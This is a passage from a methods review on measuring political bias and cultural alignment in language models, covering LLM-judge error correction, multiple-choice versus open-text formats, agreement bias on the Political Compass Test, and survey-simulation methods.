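Finer scales are also harder to apply. Lim and Röttger tested six candidate judges on 500 responses that people had labelled with their six categories. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a macro F1 score of 0.81. A category's F1 score is high only if the judge finds most of the responses that belong in it and includes few others, and macro F1 is the average across categories. The human coders did not fully agree, so some of the judge's apparent errors are on responses that people also dispute.

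Faulborn and colleagues first tried a ready-made stance detector like the one Feng and colleagues had used, but it performed poorly on their data. They then labelled 1,320 responses by hand, trained the detector on them and tested it on 264 others. When they kept only labels assigned with at least 90% confidence, the detector's macro F1 score was 0.93, about twice that of the ready-made version. This filter removed about a third of their data. If the discarded responses were mostly hedged, the remaining data would overstate how often the models take sides.

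### Whether judges have leanings of their own

A judge that errs more often on texts from one side can create or hide a political leaning, whereas equal errors on both sides mostly add noise. Comparing a judge's error rates on matched left-wing and right-wing texts with agreed labels would test for this directly, but none of the four evaluations reports doing so. The closest evidence comes from Rozado's two deliberately partisan models, whose output GPT-4o mini labelled largely as intended. This shows that GPT-4o mini can recognise strong views on both sides, but not that it correctly separates "centrist" from "left-leaning" texts.

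In Khetan and Khetan's role-play study, the judges scored even a reply written to be balanced as left-leaning. Either the judges leaned left themselves, or the reply was less balanced than its writers thought.

Anthropic compared its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with other judges. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. But judges can agree because they make the same mistake. They would also often agree by chance here, because most pairs were even-handed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 for Sonnet and GPT-5. Given their 92% agreement, this implies that they would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance.

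Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the two judges applied the same instructions differently, most of all for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one response only described the issue as complex and did not do what the user had asked. Claude rated such pairs as uneven. This difference in standards changes a model's score, but it is not evidence of a partisan leaning.

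Both companies also use their own models to judge their own models. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train its models as well as to test them, and Anthropic trains Claude for the same kind of balance that its test measures. A judge could therefore miss a bias that it shares with the model it is scoring. However, Anthropic's judge gave the top two scores to competitors' models, which is some evidence against simple favouritism.

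### Correcting for judge error

Judge errors don't necessarily cancel out, even when the judge has no political leaning. Suppose a model truly agrees with a set of statements in 30% of its texts and disagrees in the other 70%. The judge labels 90% of the agreements and 80% of the disagreements correctly, so it mistakes 20% of the disagreements for agreements. The recorded agreement is

$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.41$$

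The score is 11 points too high because there are more disagreements to mislabel. If $p$ is the recorded share, $s$ the share of true agreements labelled correctly and $t$ the share of true disagreements labelled correctly, the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{p + t - 1}{s + t - 1} = \frac{0.41 + 0.80 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.21}{0.70} = 0.30$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The same principle applies when there is a third label, "neither", but the researcher then needs to know how often each label is mistaken for each of the others.

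This correction requires more than the judge's overall accuracy. The judge in the example is right 83% of the time, but a judge with that accuracy could record anything from 13% agreement, if all its errors were missed agreements, to 47%, if they were all disagreements mislabelled as agreements. Osman and colleagues report only accuracy, so readers can't make the correction to their figures.

The correction is also only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the judge labelled 70% of disagreements correctly rather than 80%, a recorded 41% would correspond to a true share of 18%. An estimate of the judge's accuracy from a few dozen validation texts can easily be off by those 10 percentage points.

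The judge's errors can also shrink a real gap between models or create a false one. With the original error rates, two models whose answers actually agree 30% and 50% of the time would score 41% and 55%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. If both models' answers agree 30% of the time, but one model's answers are so plain that the judge labels 95% of its disagreements correctly, that model would score about 31% and the other 41%. Researchers can guard against this by validating the judge separately on each model's texts, as Röttger and colleagues did.

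## The same questions in closed and open form

A model can score differently in multiple choice and in open text because it takes different positions in the two, or because the tests differ in more than their format. To isolate the effect of format, a researcher would give one model the same statements in both forms, press it equally hard to take a side in each, and compare the answers statement by statement. The experiments published since 2024 come close to this, but most also change something besides the format.

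### Reversals on the Political Compass Test

Röttger and colleagues made an early comparison of the two formats in 2024. They used only two of their ten models, GPT-3.5 and the older version of Mistral 7B, because these gave valid answers most often when forced to choose. In multiple choice, each model answered the 62 PCT statements under ten wordings of the opening question, such as asking for its "view" or its "thoughts". Every prompt told the model to pick an option "or I will lose my job". In open form, ten other prompts asked for a piece such as a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast contribution, and told the model to take a clear stance.

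For each of the 62 statements, the study compared the position a model took under most of the multiple-choice prompts with the one it took under most of the open prompts. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but disagreed with them in open text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

Both models were also inconsistent within each format. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 statements when only the wording of the multiple-choice question changed, and to 13 when the open prompt changed. For Mistral 7B the numbers were 14 and 10. Such random variation could reverse some answers between formats, but it would do so in both directions, and all 42 reversals went the same way. The reversals therefore had a systematic cause, though it may not have been the format alone. The open prompts also set a scene, and the two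 formats applied different amounts of pressure, since a request for a clear stance is milder than a threatened job loss.

On the PCT, most of the reversals moved the models to the right on economic questions and towards the libertarian end on social ones. This could mean that multiple choice had exaggerated how left-wing the models were and understated how libertarian they were, but there is a simpler explanation that requires no change in political position.

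### How a tendency to disagree can look like ideology

The PCT counts every agreement as a political position. Agreeing that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" moves the score towards the authoritarian end, whether the model has a view on sexual morality or merely agrees with most things. According to Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction of the scoring, a general tendency to agree cancels out on the economic axis, which is evenly balanced, but moves the social score towards the authoritarian end, because agreement is the authoritarian answer to 31 of the 43 social statements.

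Suppose a model ignores the content of the statements and answers "agree" to all of them in one format and "disagree" to all of them in the other. Its economic score stays the same, but the social axis has 19 authoritarian statements with no libertarian counterpart. Changing "agree" to "disagree" on an average social item shifts the score by about 0.16 points, so its social score moves about 3 points towards the libertarian end even though the model expressed no political view in either format.

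This gives a benchmark for the 42 reversals. If a model disagreed more in open text, and every statement were equally likely to change, about half of the economic reversals would go to the right and 72% of the social reversals would go towards the libertarian end, in line with 31 of the 43 social statements. Röttger and colleagues report the actual directions as percentages, so the counts below are calculated from those percentages and the totals of 19 and 23.

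| Direction of the reversals | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Expected from more disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic statements: to the right | 4 of 6 (67%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 50% |
| Social statements: towards libertarian | 11 of 13 (85%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 72% |

The social results are close to the benchmark. Of the 16 economic reversals, 11 moved to the right, somewhat more than expected, but fair coin tosses would give at least 11 about one time in ten. Both models also scored on the libertarian left in multiple choice, so they had probably agreed with more left-wing than right-wing economic statements. Switching to disagreement on some of the statements they had agreed with would therefore push their scores to the right.

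The models' positions might still really change between formats. A model might take more libertarian positions in prose than in its chosen options, and a test made of these 62 statements could not distinguish that from a change in how readily the model agrees. The test also can't show which format distorts the results. The models may have agreed too readily when they had to pick a number, or objected too readily when they had to write an opinion piece, which tends to attack something. Reversed statements would help separate these explanations. If a model rejects both "the rich are too highly taxed" and "the rich are not taxed enough" in open text, the disagreement is a habit. Faulborn and colleagues included reversed statements in their test for this reason, but did not use them to compare formats.

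### Two larger comparisons from 2024

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Six open models, including Llama 3, Mixtral and OLMo, answered the PCT's 62 statements under 20 instructions. Half of the instructions required one of the test's four options plus an explanation, and the other half left the answer open. The researchers combined each instruction with 21 personas, which produced 156,240 responses. A Mistral model then sorted the open responses into the PCT's options, with 87% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample.

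To measure the gap between formats, they calculated the shares of responses that agreed ($A$), disagreed ($D$) or did neither ($N$) for each statement, and took the total variation distance between the open and closed shares:

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|A_o - A_c| + |D_o - D_c| + |N_o - N_c|\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the two formats give identical shares and 1 if they have no answers in common. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 80% of its closed responses and disagrees in 20%, while its open responses are 30% agreement, 50% disagreement and 20% neither. The shares differ by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.5. Half of the responses in one format would therefore have to change category to match the other.

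Llama 3 showed the same pattern as GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Without a persona, it mostly agreed with the statements in closed form. In open form it disagreed more often, and it also refused or stayed neutral more often because it didn't have to take a side. The gap between formats widened when it answered as someone on the far right. OLMo's closed answers changed least from persona to persona, but it generally had the largest gaps between formats.

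In all six models, the gap was much smaller with left-wing personas. Wright and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models lean left by default, but the way the test is built could produce the same result. Someone on the libertarian left would disagree with 31 of the 43 social statements and 9 of the 18 economic ones. A model playing that person therefore already disagrees most of the time in closed form, and a habit of disagreeing in open text could change few of its answers. Someone on the authoritarian right would agree with those 40 statements, so the same habit could reverse many of the model's answers.

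A persona can also change which option a model picks more than it changes the arguments the model gives in open responses. The researchers extracted recurring arguments from responses on personal social values, and 32 of them appeared under far-left, far-right and mainstream personas alike, including the argument that marijuana is less harmful than some legal substances. Yet the same kind of persona moved Mixtral's closed answers from one end of the compass to the other.

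These results come from fairly small models compressed to save memory, and some ignored the formatting instructions or refused to answer. In the closed condition, the researchers also asked the models to explain their choices, whereas most PCT studies only require a choice.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, both controversial (such as euthanasia) and uncontroversial (such as Thanksgiving). Translations and rewordings brought the total to about 8,000 questions. They tested GPT-4o and open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters, about five to ten times the size of Mistral 7B. For multiple choice, they put the options in random order and read the probability the model assigned to each. For the open form, they asked each model to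 "give me arguments about the following question" and used Llama 3 to classify which answer the text favoured.

Inconsistency was measured as how far a model's answer distributions lie from a central distribution between them. It is 0 when the answers are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely from one of two options to the other. By this measure, the large models were relatively consistent between multiple choice and open text, as they were between rewordings and translations. Adding an option to abstain made no significant difference.

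Moore and colleagues suggest that larger models may overcome some of the instability found in smaller ones, but size is only one of the differences between the studies. Their average includes topics that hardly anyone disagrees on, and the models were more consistent on those. Their open prompt asked for arguments rather than a personal stance, which made the model less likely to write polemically. The main analysis also made the judge choose between "supports" and "opposes", so a balanced text that leaned slightly one way counted as a full match if the model had picked that side.

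They also found that a model's answers to related questions on one topic were generally somewhat less consistent with each other in open text than in multiple choice. The Yi model was 27% more consistent in multiple choice and a Japanese model from Stability AI was 57% more consistent, but Llama 2 was 20% less consistent. People were also inconsistent across related questions, with an average score of 0.29 compared with 0.19 for Llama 3. No people answered in both formats, so the cross-format result has no human benchmark.

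### Replies to politicians' posts

In November 2026, Osman and colleagues replaced questionnaire statements with real posts by politicians. For each post, they used five multiple-choice prompts to ask whether the model was aligned with the view expressed, favoured it, found it compatible with its usual responses, agreed with it or supported it. The options amounted to support, oppose, neutral and not sure. In two open prompts, the model played a social media bot that replied to the post or quoted it with a comment.

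They checked agreement between the formats most closely for Gemma 3 12B, using 2,000 cases from ten countries. They dropped 540 cases in which fewer than four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed, which left 1,460 with a stable answer. The table shows how often the methods gave the same label for these cases.

| Methods compared | Matching cases | Share of 1,460 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice and reply | 873 | 59.8% |
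| Multiple choice and quote comment | 809 | 55.4% |
| Reply and quote comment (probable pairing) | 1,107 | 75.8% |
| All three | 714 | 48.9% |

The paper contradicts itself on the third row. It gives the agreement between the multiple-choice and quote-comment prompts as 55.4%, then as 75.8%. The second figure is probably meant for the reply and the quote comment, since that pair has no other figure and the counts add up if 1,107 belongs to it.

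The two open formats matched each other much more often than either matched multiple choice. In 393 cases (27%), the reply and the comment took the same position and the multiple-choice answer was different. All three differed in only 99 cases. This suggests a real difference between choosing and writing, because if the answers were generally unreliable, the reply and the comment would have differed from each other as well. However, the two open prompts are very similar, and one judge model labelled both sets of texts, so some of their agreement may come from shared wording or shared judging errors.

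Not all the mismatches are reversals like those found on the PCT, because a change from "neutral" to "support" counts the same as a change from "oppose" to "support". This model chose "neutral" in about 22% of its multiple-choice answers, but was instructed to express a clear opinion in its replies. A model that followed both sets of instructions would produce many mismatches without contradicting itself. The filter, however, lowers the number of mismatches, since it removed the posts on which the model was least steady. Of the original 2,000 cases, just 36% had a stable multiple-choice answer that both texts matched.

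To find out why the methods disagreed, two of the researchers read 30 mismatched cases, each with one result per method, which made 90 results. Besides the judge's few errors and the more common weak or indirect stances, they found these causes:

- In nine results, the model said that it had too little information to take a position. Five of these were multiple-choice answers and four were replies.
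- In five, the model refused to take a political position, always in multiple choice.
- In ten, it responded to a side issue and not to the post's main claim. This happened with all three methods.
- In seven, it judged the person or group involved and not the policy or action that the post described.

The refusals fit the usual behaviour of assistants, which more readily write political text than state a view of their own. In the last two causes, the methods measured attitudes to different things. If a politician attacks an opponent's tax plan, a model can choose "oppose" in response to the attack and then write a reply that criticises the plan. This is less likely with questionnaire statements, since each contains a single claim. The rates of 55% to 60% may therefore understate how well the formats would match on clearer material. They also come from one mid-sized model, and 30 cases from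 the six most common patterns of disagreement are enough to identify causes but not to estimate how common each one is.

The study handles agreement bias better than the PCT because it includes posts from governing and opposition politicians in every country. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any political group, and EuroLLM supported every group more than it opposed it, so either model could have looked partisan if the posts had come from only one side. A habit of agreeing can't explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4% and opposed 17% of the posts from Russia's ruling bloc, but supported 42% and opposed 2% of those from the Russian opposition.

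### Loaded wording in both formats

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested in both formats whether models move towards the political slant of a question. It covered ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, with seven open-weight models and three commercial ones. It labelled one side of each topic the "pro-side" and scored every answer from 1 to 5 by how far it supported that side. In multiple choice, the model rated its agreement with a statement. In open text, the model wrote at most 50 words, and the score was the median rating from three judge models.

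For the seven open-weight models, the matched scores had a correlation of 0.58, so the scores in one format account for about a third of the variation in the other (0.58² = 0.34). In 70.6% of the pairs, both scores fell on the same side of the scale, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. If, hypothetically, each format put three quarters of its answers on the pro-side, the two would match 62.5% of the time by chance alone.

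Both questions in a pair carry the same slant, which pushes both scores the same way and probably raises the correlation between the two formats. Open answers varied more from run to run, and the judges did not fully agree with each other, both of which lower the correlation. The two formats clearly measure something in common, but a researcher could not safely use a model's results in one format to predict its answer to a particular question in the other.

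The researchers slanted the questions in two ways. For contested terminology, they changed only the political vocabulary. One version asked about military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other about assistance to "the Kiev regime" during "Russia's special military operation". For premise framing, they built one side's assumption into the question, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration depresses wages. The table gives the average difference between the pro-side and anti-side versions, in points on the five-point scale, calculated from each model's results.

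| Type of slant | Models | Multiple choice | Open text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested terminology | Seven open-weight | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| Contested terminology | Three commercial | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Premise framing | Seven open-weight | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| Premise framing | Three commercial | 0.66 | 1.22 |

Before collecting the data, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues predicted larger effects in open text. The effect of premises was larger in open text for eight of the ten models, but the effect of terminology was larger in multiple choice for nine of the ten. In the open-weight models, changing only the terminology moved the answer to the other side of the scale in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of open-text pairs, although the open-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge scored the texts.

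The difference between the two tasks explains the premise result. The multiple-choice version tested whether the model endorsed the claim that immigration depresses wages and takes American workers' jobs, and the model could disagree. The open-text version asked *how* immigration does this, so the model had to challenge the premise to avoid arguing for it. A model that answers the question as asked has to explain the supposed harm, and a judge will reasonably score that explanation as anti-immigration. The researchers accept that they can't attribute the gap to response format when the tasks differ this much.

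Agreement bias also explains part of the premise effect measured in multiple choice. Suppose a model rates its agreement at 4 out of 5 both for the claim that immigrants are net contributors and for the claim that they take jobs. The scoring reverses the scale for anti-side claims, so the second 4 becomes a 2. This counts as a framing effect of 2 points, although the model has only agreed with two claims that are not strictly incompatible. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each topic in each country, the open-weight models agreed with both sides' claims in 19.9% of cases, and those cases accounted for 38.0% of the measured premise effect. The bias was weaker in the commercial models, for which the figures were 8.7% and 16.3%.

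### Whether the shift has a general direction

The match rates and correlations measure how closely two formats agree, but not which one places a model further left. Evidence on direction has to come from scores on a political scale, and there is little of it outside the PCT.

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) includes a small comparison of the two formats. The researchers trained left-wing and right-wing versions of two small models, Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on statements from party manifestos. The training moved the models' closed answers to voting advice statements in the intended directions on most issues. Every version then wrote opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation and public ownership. As in the closed test, the left-trained versions were furthest left, the originals were in the middle and the right-trained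 versions were the least left-wing. But nearly all the versions, including the right-trained ones, leaned left in open text.

The rightward economic shift from the PCT experiment does not appear here. There was also less room for agreement bias, because the summaries did not start from a statement that the model had to accept or reject. The check covered only four policy issues, which the researchers picked because the training had affected them strongly, and this made it more likely that both formats would give the same order. It also compares average leanings rather than individual answers, so a model could change its position on many questions and keep the same average.

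Even the shift from agreement to disagreement does not seem to occur in all open text. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, six recent models wrote texts on 107 propositions from the Swedish election of 2026. When the prompts presented the issues neutrally, no proposition had a majority of texts against it, and on 77 of them most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent. The study had no multiple-choice condition, and it warns that the wording and choice of propositions may explain the result. It also stresses that agreeing with a proposition is not in itself left-wing or right-wing, since the propositions point in different political directions. Still, if writing freely made models object to any statement they received, most texts should have opposed at least some of the 107 propositions.

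The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that open-text answers move models left or right. The clearest pattern is that a few models from 2023 and 2024 shifted from agreeing to disagreeing with statements on the PCT. The political direction of that shift depends largely on how the statements are worded. If most of the social statements had been libertarian, the same shift would have made these models look more authoritarian.

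## Matching the opinions of human groups and cultures

Political scales compare a model's answers with positions that the test's designers have labelled left or right. Other studies compare them with the opinions of real people. The results of these studies depend on which people are chosen, and on whether the model answers for itself or tries to answer as those people would. Some formats that work well for estimating other people's opinions can't be used to record the model's own.

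### Resembling a group and predicting it

To find out which population a model resembles by default, researchers ask it survey questions without assigning it a role and see which people gave the closest answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* asked each model questions from the European Social Survey 20 times with no system prompt, then compared the answers with those of respondents in 29 European countries and Israel.

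Prediction is a different task, in which the researcher describes a person or group, asks the model how they would answer, and scores its accuracy. The language of a question can make it unclear which of the two tasks the model is doing, because a question in Spanish may prompt it to answer as a Spaniard or a Mexican would. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) deliberately does not specify a country when several share a language, in order to measure the model's default rather than its skill at imitating one culture.

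A model whose default answers are close to one culture can still adjust them for another when given a persona. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of generating text. JEV answered the 24 questions of the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire on national culture, as Saudi personas, as matched American personas and with no persona. The answers without a persona were closer to those of the American personas than to those of the Saudi ones, though distinct from both. Saudi personas still moved the answers in the direction in which the two countries' published scores differ, under all eight wordings of the request. The default result is limited in the same way as the comparison of ChatGPT with its own imitation of Democrats, because JEV supplied both sets of answers.

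### Distances between opinion distributions

Total variation distance, which Wright and colleagues used to compare two formats, can also measure how far a model's answers are from a population's. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the population's shares for each answer option.

Suppose 50% of people want the government to spend more, 30% want it to spend the same and 20% want it to spend less. A model that always answers "more" is at a distance of (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5 from public opinion. A model that states 45%, 35% and 20% is at (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 2 = 0.05. Both models identify the most common view, but only the second reflects the disagreement. Even giving each option a third, which requires no knowledge of public opinion, produces a distance of 0.17, much smaller than the first model's.

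Total variation ignores the order of the options. Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. For the model that always answers "more", 30% of the answers have to move one step and 20% have to move two, for an average of 0.7 steps. A model that always answers "the same" is also 0.7 steps away, because 70% of its answers have to move one step. By total variation the first model is closer, at 0.5 against 0.7, so the choice of measure can turn a clear ranking into a tie. Wasserstein distance suits ordered answers such as degrees of agreement, and total variation suits a choice between parties.

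With either measure, recording only one answer per question amounts to assuming that the model always gives that answer. Its distance from a divided population will then be large, whatever its opinions are.

### Asking for the percentages

A researcher can instead ask the model to state what share of a group would choose each option. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this format with two others. In one, the researchers read the token probabilities of the options. In the other, the model wrote a string of 30 answers, such as "ABBBA...", to represent 30 members of the group.

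They first told a model how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from that bias, while the percentages it stated and the strings of 30 flips it wrote were much closer. Lack of knowledge can't explain the error, since the prompt contained the answer.

The same pattern appeared when five models estimated the opinions of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country. GPT-4's average total variation distance was 0.229 with stated distributions, 0.278 with strings of answers and 0.550 with token probabilities. Its token probabilities were therefore less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which scored 0.363. Raising the temperature in the calculation, which spreads the probabilities more evenly, reduced GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469.

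Meister and colleagues also report a distance of about 0.71 for a guess that puts everything on the most common answer, which is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. By their definition, this distance would be one minus the most common answer's share, so that share would average only 29%. On questions with four or so options, a guess split equally among them should then have had a distance well below 0.363.

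The "knowledge-to-simulation gap" is the accuracy lost when a model produces individual answers instead of stating their distribution. The distance from the true distribution was 9% larger for GPT-3.5 and 44% larger for Anthropic's Opus when they produced strings of answers than when they stated percentages. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

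Stated distributions are still only estimates. On American polls and a survey about books, GPT-4 scored 0.204 and human guessers scored 0.250 (lower is better), but people are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think. Models also exaggerated differences between groups. When asked how likely they were to read a given book, models playing Democrats answered "very unlikely" 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 33% and 12% among the Democrats surveyed. Giving the models the real results of five similar questions reduced this stereotyping.

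These results partly explain why models tuned on human feedback matched most groups so badly in studies from 2023. Those studies used token probabilities, and a model that puts 99% on one option will be far from any divided group. But stated distributions can't replace token probabilities for testing which groups a model resembles by default. A model asked to state a distribution is answering a factual question about other people, and it could answer correctly whatever its own leaning.

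### Eight ways to simulate a voter

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest comparison of formats for prediction, covering eight methods and 32 million simulated answers. Four of the methods were described under direct classification: plain first-token probabilities, first-token probabilities restricted to valid options, the answer prefix, and structured output. In the fifth, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving an option, and in the sixth it stated a distribution. In the last two, the model answered in free text and then classified its own answer, either as one option or as a distribution.

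The study simulated respondents from four surveys. Three were about voting and covered 4,270 Americans in 2016, 1,976 Germans in 2017 and 6,771 Germans in 2025. The fourth had seven questions on social and cultural change for Americans in 2021, and the study sampled 500 of its respondents. The study used ten open-weight models, counting two Qwen 3 models twice, with reasoning on and off. Each prompt described one respondent and told the model that it was a political scientist predicting responses.

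Ahnert and colleagues scored how well the simulated answers matched individual respondents using macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. They then used a regression to estimate how much each method changed the score relative to plain first-token probabilities, for the same model and the same version of the option list.

| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | US attitudes, 2021 |
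|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted choice (structured output) | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.218 | +0.015 (not significant) |
| Reasoning, then choice | +0.138 | +0.219 | +0.196 | +0.052 |
| Open answer, then classification | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.184 | +0.037 |

All three methods clearly beat first-token probabilities on votes, and they differ from each other by less than 0.04 on every survey. Pooled across the surveys, the gains over first-token probabilities were 1.54 standard deviations for restricted choice, 1.58 for reasoning then choice, and 1.44 for open answer then classification. Having the model generate its choice therefore mattered much more than having it write something first. Part of the gain in the table comes from avoiding invalid answers, which counted as wrong and were more common with token probabilities. But the gain remains in the pooled results, which leave out runs with more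 than 10% invalid answers.

The ranking of response formats changes when the aim is to match groups. Ahnert and colleagues added up the simulated answers for groups such as women, people from one state and each age bracket, then compared each total with the real one. Stated distributions matched best overall, scoring 1.43 standard deviations better than first-token probabilities. The improvement over first-token probabilities was 1.09 for reasoning followed by a choice, 0.88 for an open answer that was then classified, and 0.85 for restricted choice. For the 2025 German vote, however, free text classified as a distribution did slightly better than a distribution stated directly.

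On the American vote of 2016, the three methods in the table matched individuals better than first-token probabilities did, but groups no better or worse. Matching individuals can conflict with matching groups. Suppose 100 voters have the same description, and 70 of them voted for one candidate and 30 for the other. The best guess for each voter is the first candidate, which is right 70% of the time but predicts a unanimous group, at a distance of 0.3 from the truth. A model that gives 70% and 30% for each voter matches the group exactly. Real surveys contain many people who didn't vote as their description would suggest, including a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Trump.

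Turning on Qwen 3's reasoning mode did not consistently improve results. At the individual level, it raised both the 8B and 32B models' scores on the attitude questions but did not raise either model's score on any of the three votes. At the group level, it helped the 8B model and slightly hurt the 32B model. The study tested only Qwen 3's default reasoning, so a prompt that told the model what to consider about a voter might work better.

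The methods also differed in how consistent the answers stayed when the option list changed, such as by reversing its order or adding letters. In the largest models, agreement across four versions of the list was 0.76 for open answer then classification, 0.74 for restricted choice, 0.69 for reasoning then choice, and 0.60 for stated distributions. The last figure may be lower because the researchers took the largest share of each distribution as the answer. If a model states 48% for one party and 47% for another, a trivial change can reverse their order. In models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, agreement was no higher than 0.20 for any of the four methods.

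### Why good predictions do not reveal a leaning

The study does not show that restricted choice or stated distributions are also the best formats for measuring a model's own political alignment. The researchers could score answers about voters because the voters had reported their ballots, but there is no such record of a model's own leaning.

Good prediction also requires that the model's own leaning not affect its answers. For example, a model that leans left by default might be used to simulate conservatives in two formats. If the simulated conservatives sound like conservatives in the first format but somewhat like the model in the second, the first format predicts better, while the second reveals more about the model's default. A ranking by accuracy could therefore be the reverse of the one needed to study that default. Ahnert and colleagues keep the two aims separate and say that it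 remains to be shown whether their results apply to studies of the models themselves.

### Cultural values in closed questionnaires

Studies of cultural alignment make the same kind of comparison, but with the values of countries instead of the opinions of voters. Most use the World Values Survey or the Values Survey Module. The module's 24 questions yield scores on six dimensions proposed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism. On closed-form questions, models tend to resemble the United States. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared several models with 20 countries on Hofstede's survey and found that the United States was the closest match by a wide margin.

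Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such findings on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first is stability, the assumption that results stay the same when the test changes in ways that don't alter its meaning. They gave the models 180 opinion questions, reversed the order of the options, and asked for either the number of an option or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which is roughly how far a typical country is from the average. But people's answers also depend on how a survey presents its options, and the study did not measure how far the same changes would move a country's average.

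A second test measured choices instead of stated values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs, for example one individualist and one collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. The table shows how much four changes to the request affected the ratings across Hofstede's six dimensions.

| Change to the request | Effect, smallest to largest | Dimensions with a significant effect |
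|---|---|---|
| Compare two letters or rate each alone | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Use a scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 to 0.088 | 5 of 6 |
| Answer as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Give reasons before rating, or only rate | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

Asking for reasons had the largest effect, on long-term versus short-term orientation. Khan and colleagues calculated effects differently for changes with two versions (the first and last rows) and changes with three (the middle rows), so sizes are directly comparable only within each of these pairs. A larger effect was also not always a significant one, since asking for reasons had a significant effect of 0.283 on one dimension and a non-significant effect of 0.298 on another. The rewritten letters may differ in quality as well as culture, so some of these shifts may reflect judgments about what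 makes a good application.

The second assumption, extrapolation, is that a match on a few cultural dimensions predicts a match on the rest. Khan and colleagues had the models answer for 65 countries, grouped the countries by their scores on some of the dimensions, and checked whether the groups resembled those based on all six. With few dimensions, the resemblance was close to chance. Real survey data from those countries gave the same result, so the problem comes from summarising any culture by a few dimensions and is not specific to language models.

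The third assumption is steerability, the idea that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. With a published cultural prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised on half the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. The models still failed the test, but how badly they failed depended on the prompt. The comparison is also harsh on the models if, as seems likely, each country is represented by its average answer. These averages lie between the options and close to one another, but a model has to pick one option, as an individual citizen would.

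Khan and colleagues also show that leaving out a neutral option can create a cultural bias. When GPT-4o compared the value of lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, it ranked some nationalities above others, but it chose "no preference" every time once a neutral midpoint was added.

Reasoning doesn't consistently bring models' cultural answers closer to people's either. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small models 143 prompts from the World Values Survey and had them answer with only a number or with a justification first. Distance is the average squared difference from a country's mean answers, and between countries it ranges from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). With sampled answers, justification brought three models closer to Americans, and Mistral's distance fell from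 0.041 to 0.022, but EuroLLM's rose from 0.059 to 0.125. When the software always picked the most probable token, justification doubled Mistral's distance, from 0.094 to 0.188. A study of Mistral alone could therefore find that reasoning improves or worsens cultural alignment, depending on how tokens were chosen.

Although Mistral matched closely, its answers to different questions were tied together more rigidly than people's are. In real populations, answers to different questions go together to some extent. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured these links across repeated runs of each model. Mistral's differed from those of Americans by 1.62, while the populations of different countries differed from each other by at most 0.95. The distances in this section compare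 one question at a time, so they would not detect this.

### Closed and open cultural tests

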